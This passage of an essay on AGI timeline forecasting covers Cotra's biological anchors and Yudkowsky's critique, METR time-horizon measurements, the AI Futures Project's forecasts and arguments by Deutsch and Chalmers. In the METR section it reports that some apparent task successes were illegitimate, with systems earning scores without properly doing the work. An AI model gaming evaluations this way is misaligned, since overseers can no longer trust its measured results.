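Cotra's figures partly support nostalgebraist. In her model, about three orders of magnitude more compute raise the probability of transformative AI from 34 to 52 per cent, and about four more raise it to 78 per cent, her figure for 2100. Each order of magnitude adds about six points because she spread the possible thresholds over more than twenty orders, so the long-run forecast depends heavily on how much cheaper computing gets. But the six points come from her view of the threshold, not from Moore's Law. Someone who placed all the probability near the top of her range would get almost no chance of AGI from the same hardware. The objection also has less force for early dates, since most of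 the recent growth has come from spending and algorithms.

### A latest date instead of a likely one

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had mistaken an upper bound on the date for a prediction of it. Cotra had estimated when transformative AI could be built in one expensive way. A new paradigm, meaning a method that scaling up today's systems would not produce, would only make AGI arrive earlier than that, which would not refute a claim about the latest date.

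The bound holds only if the compute-heavy method works at all. Yudkowsky called this assumption "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for a brain, would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version of the assumption was tentative but probably true. He didn't expect the exact design to be enough, but he thought something close to it, with decades of further innovations, was a strong contender.

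Events since then support Karnofsky on this point, because developers have continued to get large gains from neural networks trained by gradient descent. But later systems also differ from GPT-3 in how they learn and how long they work on an answer, so their success is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's guess. Nobody can yet show that the gains will continue until AGI.

*Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* questions even the evolution anchor, which looks like the safest bound because evolution did produce general intelligence. A project with as much compute as evolution used would still have to decide what kinds of program to search through. Nobody knows how to specify a set of programs that includes one capable of growing into an AGI and is also small or orderly enough to search efficiently.

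Karnofsky's defence also treats Cotra's forecast as only a latest date for AGI, which gives up the estimate readers valued, that AGI is as likely as not by 2050. Cotra herself treated the result as a rough central estimate after weighing the reasons for earlier and later dates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report as a big step towards modelling what drives AI progress, but doubts that its arguments should make anyone much less uncertain about the date.

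### What Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky's subtitle makes a claim about a track record, and his main example is Moravec. In the essay, Moravec estimates in 1988 that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, expects supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and concludes that strong AI will arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes, but strong AI did not arrive then.

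Several commenters on the essay say that this misdescribes Moravec. Christiano quotes Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Christiano reads this as a prediction that AI would transform the world sometime between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, found that the book predicts brain-level power in a personal computer within 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. The essayist gwern adds that in Moravec's later work cheap hardware is only a precondition, and researchers still need time to turn it into capable systems. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have revised a mistaken argument between 1988 and 1998, after his earlier dates had come to look less likely, a suggestion Christiano thought uncharitable.

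If Christiano and Kokotajlo have read the book correctly, Moravec's forecast has not failed, since it extends to 2028 or even 2038. That removes the best example from the track record, but it doesn't affect the argument about what the builders know, because Moravec could be right about the decade and still have had poor grounds for his forecast.

Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar charge against Cotra. He cites a rule, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that any forecaster will say AI is thirty years away, and in 2020 Cotra said 2050. Karnofsky replied that people who used her analysis had reached quite different median estimates, from 15 years or less to his own 40.

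### Would the trend have survived a different history?

The dispute so far has been about R, the compute that AGI requires. Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to check the other half of such a forecast, the trend itself. Moore's Law comes with no stated mechanism to examine, so they propose asking whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently, which they call a counterfactual resiliency check. According to *Counterfactual resiliency*, a short definition, a model fails if there is a likely alternative history in which its inputs stay the same but the event it predicts happens differently. It also fails if the event happens just as before but the inputs change so much that the model would have predicted something else.

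Armstrong and colleagues apply the check to a model by Robin Hanson, who treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions. He uses their spacing to estimate when the next one will come and how fast it will be, and he argues that AI will cause it. But a different climate or geography could have moved the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have started a slow industrial revolution, and a Europe without large coal reserves might have had a late one. Any of these changes would shift Hanson's date for AI without necessarily making AI easier or harder to build. His model does badly on the check because it depends on accidents that seem to have little to do with AI.

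Moore's Law does much better, because Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to imagine a technological civilisation lasting through the past fifty years without exponential growth in computing. That growth has already continued through several changes of hardware, so the loss of one invention would probably not have stopped it. They note that the law may depend on a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. Kurzweil's broad law of accelerating change, which covers biological evolution as well as technology, does badly because a meteor or a second, worse Black Death could have altered the timing, but it does well when restricted to computing.

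The check relies on people's sense of which histories are plausible, so it is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. It also gives less support to recent forecasts than the result for Moore's Law suggests. Those forecasts extend the growth of training compute, which sped up sharply in about 2010. If deep learning had caught on five years later, or investors had lost interest in it, that growth could easily have been different. Most of the growth in effective compute would therefore probably do worse on the check than Moore's Law does.

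Even if a computing trend holds up, inferring a date for AGI from it still depends on expert judgement, and Armstrong and colleagues give reasons to expect that judgement to be poor. Experts tend to do well when they can repeat a task and get quick feedback, and nobody who predicts the arrival of AGI has been able to do either.

### The dispute in 2026

Alexander returned to these critics in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. As he understood Yudkowsky, a new paradigm would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, and no allowance for better algorithms could account for it, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920. Alexander finds that no such shift has occurred. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and the relation between compute and performance has mostly held. The closest thing to a break came in 2024, when developers began to let models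 compute for much longer before answering. The length of the tasks AI systems could complete then grew faster than before, but he doesn't count this as a new paradigm.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's review, argues instead that this longer calculation, known as test-time compute, is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Earlier generations of GPT each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last, while GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress nevertheless sped up, so training compute alone had become a worse guide to progress. A reader objects that the gain is limited, because a model that calculates for long enough costs more than a human worker.

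Part of this disagreement is about how much change Yudkowsky was predicting. He expected the builders of AGI to take a route that nobody at Open Philanthropy knew, at least if it arrived as late as 2040, and nothing since 2020 clearly fits that description. But he also wrote that even an improvement within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculations if it halved the computing power needed more often than every two years. Recent estimates for language models put the halving time at well under a year, so he was right by that standard.

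The rest of the disagreement is about method. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* compares Cotra's work to an estimate made by multiplying rough guesses. If five independent guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, their errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or a little under five. This doesn't help if one of the guesses concerns the wrong quantity. The reply also criticises Alexander's finding that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. It describes an economist who forecasts sensible growth overall, but only because a 10 per cent chance of the Second Coming offsets a 10 per cent chance of help from aliens. A prime minister would doubt this economist even if the average were reasonable. The comparison is deliberately unfair, but it correctly shows that an average can look right for bad reasons.

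Alexander gives Yudkowsky more credit for his dates than for his expectation of a new paradigm. He reads Yudkowsky as arguing that either deep learning leads to AGI quickly, or it is so slow that somebody finds a better method first, and that AGI comes before 2050 in both cases. The first now looks more likely, and Alexander judges the reasoning "basically on the mark". But deep learning could also stall and its replacement could take many decades to find. Yudkowsky could set this possibility aside only because he expected research to move fast.

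Cotra also brought her own median forward, to about 2040 by 2022. Her 2020 model had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident, because it used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is premature in declaring Yudkowsky's forecast right and Cotra's wrong, because both concern an event that has not clearly happened. For now, we can only compare old forecasts with newer ones. Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" is also much easier to get right than Cotra's full set of probabilities. The record does support his suspicion of the algorithmic part of her model, where she made her largest error. He rejected the whole calculation because knowledge is hard to measure.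 But researchers later measured algorithmic progress, if roughly, and when they put the new figures into a model of the same kind, its date moved much closer to his.

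## Forecasts from measured AI capabilities, and the assumptions they rest on

Many forecasters now extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do instead of from the computing power behind them. A performance trend already includes the effects of cheaper chips, higher spending, better algorithms and longer computation before each answer, so forecasters don't have to measure these separately and guess how they combine, which is where Cotra and Davidson made their largest errors. Extending a performance trend also doesn't require an estimate of how fast the brain computes.

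Most tests can't support a long trend, because scores can't rise above 100 per cent. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top score on leading tests within two years of the tests' release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, avoids this limit by measuring a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. This scale has no maximum, and people who know nothing about computers can understand its unit.

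### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, whose results it can score automatically. It times skilled people on them, then has an AI system attempt each task several times. The system usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for 12 hours, since it may finish in minutes.

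A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80 per cent figure was about the same as for older models.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version of the measurement, with more tasks and revised estimates for many models. The 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. Other groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, later estimated the recent doubling time at about four months.

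The longest time horizon METR has published is "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks that mattered most to the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If a system succeeds at nearly all the tasks, METR can't tell how much longer a task would have to be for the system to fail.

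The estimates are rough even below that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026, which put the 50 per cent horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) and the 80 per cent horizon at about an hour and a half (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR thought the companies' unreleased models had probably reached 16 hours or more at 50 per cent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 per cent. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate, meaning the system had earned the score without properly doing the task.

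### From a horizon to a date

The formula from Carla's example converts these measurements into dates. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, it takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, doublings to reach a work-month and 7.0 to reach a work-year. The table counts from March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a work-month | Horizon of a work-year |
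|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |

All six dates fall before 2030. They depend at least as much on the choice of doubling time as on the choice of horizon, and they also depend on the starting point. The range of 5 to 61 hours spans 3.6 doublings, slightly more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a work-month. At four months per doubling, that uncertainty alone spreads each date over about 14 months.

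Using these dates to forecast AGI requires assuming a threshold, the task length a system must handle to count as AGI, and it isn't obvious what that should be. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear solutions, so a system could finish year-long programming projects and still be unable to run a school. A work-year may therefore be too low. But most of a person's year consists of shorter pieces of work. A system that could divide a project well, keep good notes and check each piece might need a horizon of only a few days, in which case a work-year is too high.

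### How reliable is reliable enough?

The table uses a success rate of 50 per cent, but few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. If the 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is an hour and a half, k in the formula is two-thirds. The same curve gives a 90 per cent horizon of about 27 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 44 seconds. The 99 per cent figure is very uncertain, because a few faulty tasks can distort the curve at such high success rates.

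A stricter reliability standard mainly delays the forecast date. METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant. At a ratio of eight, or three doublings, requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 adds 12 months to a forecast that uses a four-month doubling time, or about 19 months if the doubling time is 196 days. Requiring 99 per cent would add about ten doublings, which would take more than three years even at the faster rate.

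The right standard depends on how easily people can catch a failure. If a computer can test the result in seconds, a system that succeeds half the time is very useful, because it can try again. If a mistake takes weeks to discover, even a 99 per cent success rate may be too low. AGI would have to do both kinds of work, so no single success rate suits the whole definition.

### Test tasks and real work

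Tasks that a computer can score are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to argue that this makes the test results badly misleading. He finds that the AI systems OpenAI's own staff use succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, compared with about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. On METR's test, however, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours in early 2026.

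For later models, Naam estimates the METR horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By that estimate, the horizon on test tasks was 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the subject may be up to ten times faster. If the expert is ten times faster, the messiness of real work has to explain only a three- or fourfold gap. The 2,000-hour threshold would also fall to 200 expert hours if it was set in the slower programmers' hours. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to 200 hours takes about 9.6 doublings, which at four months each would end around December 2029. Starting instead from METR's four hours in March 2026 and keeping the 2,000-hour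 threshold gives March 2029, so the gap delays the date by only about nine months, even though it looks very large on a chart.

Naam recognises that growth closes such gaps. His more serious claim is that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the four-month doubling time doesn't apply to real work and the 2029 dates are too early. But this is a few months of data from one company. Researchers may also hand over harder work as their tools get better, which would hold down the success rate even as the systems improved.

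### Whether the curve keeps its shape

The table also assumes that every doubling takes the same time. At four months each, seven doublings take 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the seven take 21 months, and if each takes 10 per cent longer, they take 38. The forecast date for the work-year is December 2027 in the faster case and May 2029 in the slower one, but the first few doublings would look much the same in both.

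Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several such curves by fitting them to past results on four measures of AI ability and checking how well each predicts held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This method is better than judging a chart by eye, but it can't show whether the faster growth will last. Developers may have got a one-time gain by moving compute into a new kind of training, and the pace could fall back once that training takes up a large share of their budgets.

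Some also argue on conceptual grounds that growth in the horizon must speed up. An AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, so a curve that leads to such an AI must steepen at some point. Absurd as it sounds, a steepening curve can reach infinity on a definite date. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The reasoning is fair if AGI has to match people at tasks of every length, but it doesn't show when the steepening would start, and a system with a finite horizon of several years might satisfy most people's definition of AGI first.

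### The AI Futures Project's model

Growth would be steeper if AI helped to build better AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on this possibility. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined such a process month by month. The title gives the year they then thought most likely for AGI. Their median forecasts were somewhat later, because they thought a long delay was possible but AGI could not arrive much sooner than 2027.

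In December 2025 the group released a fuller model. In outline, it has three stages.

- Computing power and research raise effective compute, and the time horizon rises with it, until AI can do all the coding at an AI company. The forecaster has to decide what horizon this requires.
- AI gets better at what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, until it can replace the human researchers as well.
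- The automated researchers go on improving AI, while further improvements become harder to find. Progress explodes if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and fades if they don't.

In the AI Futures Project's model, as in Davidson's, AI speeds up research throughout, so the model combines a measured trend with a causal account of what drives it. Physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres hold back progress, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese commentary on the model. The commentary gives the model's typical dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

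Eleven months later the group brought its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had still given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that members of the group also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

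### The evidence behind the change

The biggest reason for the change was a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

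METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up its own progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that the scenario in *AI 2027* did not reach until five months later. According to an earlier post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

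Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own warnings about the figure of 1.9. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

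In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a far higher estimate of their own gains, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. For example, if researchers write their programs in a tenth of the time but still wait a week for each experiment to run, the company gains little.

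The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam thinks Anthropic gained speed partly by catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's, since training compute is only one of those inputs, but it makes the 80 per cent estimate harder to defend.

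Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made the work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

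Even some people who expect AGI soon thought that the AI Futures Project had changed its forecast too much. Thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent and asked why forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on one company's graph. He had already assumed much of the acceleration based on what the companies were saying, so the same study changed his forecast only slightly. How far a result should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand, which can't be determined from the graph.

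### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A discussion later that month between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed that the evidence can support very different forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

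Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over what happens when AI researchers improve AI without a large increase in computing power or new data. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to help produce the next. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. As it does, he expects current weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data AI systems need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop could happen, but doubts that it would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. He says there isn't enough evidence to be highly confident that it would.

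Extending the horizon curve can't settle this. The loop has never run without people, so nobody has measured how quickly improvements get harder to find when automated researchers do all the work on a fixed supply of chips. Forecasters have to infer that rate from earlier research, in which computing power and the number of researchers usually grew together. Both men could agree on every value METR has published and still give different dates. Sarma and colleagues found this kind of disagreement more widely, with people of similar training in the same organisations often drawing very different conclusions from the same data.

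Patel writes that the two men agree their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that either would be reason enough to make serious plans. Figures like these are closer to betting odds than to the result of a calculation. One striking result could be enough to move Erdil from 20 per cent, or odds of four to one against, to 50 per cent, or even odds. He would need evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming before 2029 as if it isn't.

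Some of that evidence should arrive soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. If AI can do only what Erdil expects by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the year, but not necessarily about the feedback loop.

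### Why build a model at all?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so they tried to be concrete and quantitative. This is a reason to publish a quantitative model even when its results depend so heavily on judgement that stating the judgement alone may seem more honest. They also invited people to argue with the result and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland and colleagues likewise admitted that their November update might contain errors and asked readers to correct them.

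The case for this approach is that a critic can find a wrong assumption, replace it and see how far the predicted date moves. John Crox did this with Davidson's model, using better figures for algorithmic progress. Thomas Kwa of METR rebuilt the AI Futures Project's model with only eight parameters, which makes it easier to see which assumptions most affect the forecast. If someone has only a feeling that AGI is fifteen years away, a critic has nothing comparable to examine, and if the prediction fails, its failure won't show which belief was wrong.

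This is a good defence of explicit models as a way of learning, but it doesn't make the dates they currently predict accurate. A model can have many adjustable parts and still leave out the one that matters, as Yudkowsky said of Cotra's. Critics can replace the AI Futures Project's assumption about research taste with their own, but they can't recheck METR's estimate of how much AI contributed at Anthropic because they don't have the data.

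## Conceptual arguments that AGI is possible and will come eventually

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when AGI will arrive, but both assume that people can build it. Several philosophers and physicists have argued for this assumption without relying on data about AI progress. They argue from the physics of computation, the prospect of copying a brain, and the fact that evolution has already produced intelligent beings.

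### What a universal computer can simulate

In the mid-1930s Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed the Church–Turing thesis. It holds that one simple kind of machine, the Turing machine, can carry out every effective computation, roughly anything a person could work out by following fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes extending this idea to physics and the mind as a modern reworking. The original thesis was about calculation and had no implications for brains.

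In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, David Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, which states that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. An ordinary digital computer can't perfectly simulate a classical system, because classical quantities vary continuously and the system therefore has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. Deutsch described a theoretical quantum computer that, as far as anyone then knew, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system.

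A brain is a finite physical system, so some program would make a universal computer behave as a brain does. Human brains are generally intelligent, so a computer running that program would be too. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject this argument that AGI is possible because they think no one can model a system as complex as the brain accurately enough.

Deutsch treats his principle as a claim about physics, comparable to the conservation of energy, and accepts that logic alone doesn't guarantee it. A well-tested theory of some process that no computer could simulate would refute it. Quanta Magazine (2015) describes a modified version, which says a computer can efficiently approximate any physical system to any desired accuracy. Nobody has derived this version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists don't yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. That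 problem affects the physics of evaporating black holes, but it matters for AGI only if thinking depends on quantum gravity. An approximation is enough for AGI, which has to match people's abilities rather than reproduce a particular brain exactly.

Deutsch's original principle doesn't require efficiency. A computer that took a trillion years to simulate one second of thought would satisfy it. Even if a fast program exists, somebody still has to find it. There are about 10^2,400,000 possible one-megabyte files, and the argument implies only that at least one file of some size is an AGI.

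Deutsch makes much the same point himself. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that universality shows what a machine could do with unlimited time and computing power. Deutsch replied that the main thing missing was the knowledge needed to write the program, which he thinks will take a philosophical breakthrough. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, includes a summary of one of his talks that describes AGI as inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent.

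The argument from universality shows that AGI is possible, but not that it is inevitable. Deutsch also believes that, with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve. Even with that premise, AGI will arrive only if people search long enough for the knowledge to build it. To predict the decade in which it will arrive, he would need to know how much computing the program requires and how long people will take to write it.

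### Copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument that includes a claim about time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and reasons as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

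Emulating a brain means simulating its internal workings in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately. Chalmers defines a machine as any system of parts that interact according to laws, so his argument doesn't require the brain to be a computer. If the brain relies on processes that no digital computer can reproduce, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. His argument could therefore hold even if Deutsch's principle is false. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the emulation is conscious. He gives more weight to the possibility that something nonphysical affects how the brain works, though he sees little evidence for it.

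A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers's examples are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, and he thinks people's motives are the most likely obstacle. A nuclear war that prevented AGI would count as a defeater, but the discovery that the problem is too hard would not. If everything that could prevent AGI counted, his conclusion would be nearly empty, since AGI will obviously arrive unless something prevents it. He admits that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, are hard to classify.

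Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this meaning to be cautious, since other writers had predicted AGI or something beyond it within decades. He supports the second premise, which contains the claim about time, with two arguments. The first is that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and so can emulate any machine. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The first argument shows at most that emulation is possible, while the second is a reason to expect it eventually but includes no rate of progress.

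Chalmers gave a rough timeline in a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*. He expected scientists to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way those connections change by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining details of the neurons and the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These "seat-of-the-pants estimates", as he called them, put emulation at about 2300.

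Emulation would be sufficient for AGI, so if Chalmers is right, AGI will arrive by 2300 at the latest unless a defeater intervenes. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that emulation would succeed by 2300 without a defeater, and who puts the chance of a defeater at 30 per cent, should give AGI by 2300 a probability of at least 63 per cent.

To narrow the date to a decade, forecasters need to know how much detail a brain emulation requires. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists how much computation several models need to simulate a neuron in real time. A simple model needs about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models need a thousand to ten thousand times more than the electrically realistic one. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need a hundred to a thousand times less than the simple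 one. For a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons, the total runs from roughly 10¹¹ to 10²¹ operations per second. Ordinary computers were then taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so the choice of model could move the date by about 67 years. Forecasters would also have to estimate when scanners will be able to record the necessary detail.

In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He based this forecast on the history of AI, where every method had proved harder than its pioneers expected, and on his view that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. Neither consideration is part of the emulation argument, so if AGI arrives well before 2040, that will count against his personal forecast but not against the argument.

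### Evolution and luck

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce AI much faster and, again, before long. In a stricter version, he specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which rules out supernatural help and extraordinary luck.

Shulman and Bostrom question whether anyone can know that luck played such a small part. They compare a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, everyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is consistent with either scenario.

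This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence looks the same in both scenarios because nobody is around to see the failures. It weakens the evolutionary argument but not the emulation argument, because a brain is available to copy however unlikely its origin was. In his reply, Chalmers therefore relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

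The strength of the objection depends on what people should conclude from the fact that they exist, which is a disputed question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom consider two answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

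They illustrate the difference with a fair coin. God creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Knowing this, you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under SSA, you were certain to get such a room if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number exactly cancels that factor of 100, so heads and tails are equally likely.

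Under SSA, with all intelligent beings as the group, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens easily or hardly ever. The observation therefore has a probability of one in both scenarios and favours neither. Under SIA, the easy scenario contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so its odds relative to the hard scenario rise by the same factor. Even if other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still be almost certain that it is false.

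Many people would see this as a reason to distrust SIA. It also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided there is any chance at all that it does. Chalmers is still fairly sympathetic to SIA. Even if he is right, SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and if it usually appeared much sooner, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it came so late.

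### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who prefer SSA can look for evidence that observers aren't guaranteed to find. The selection effect guarantees only that observers will see that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors. Clever animals on other branches of the family tree are therefore real evidence that intelligence is not very hard to evolve.

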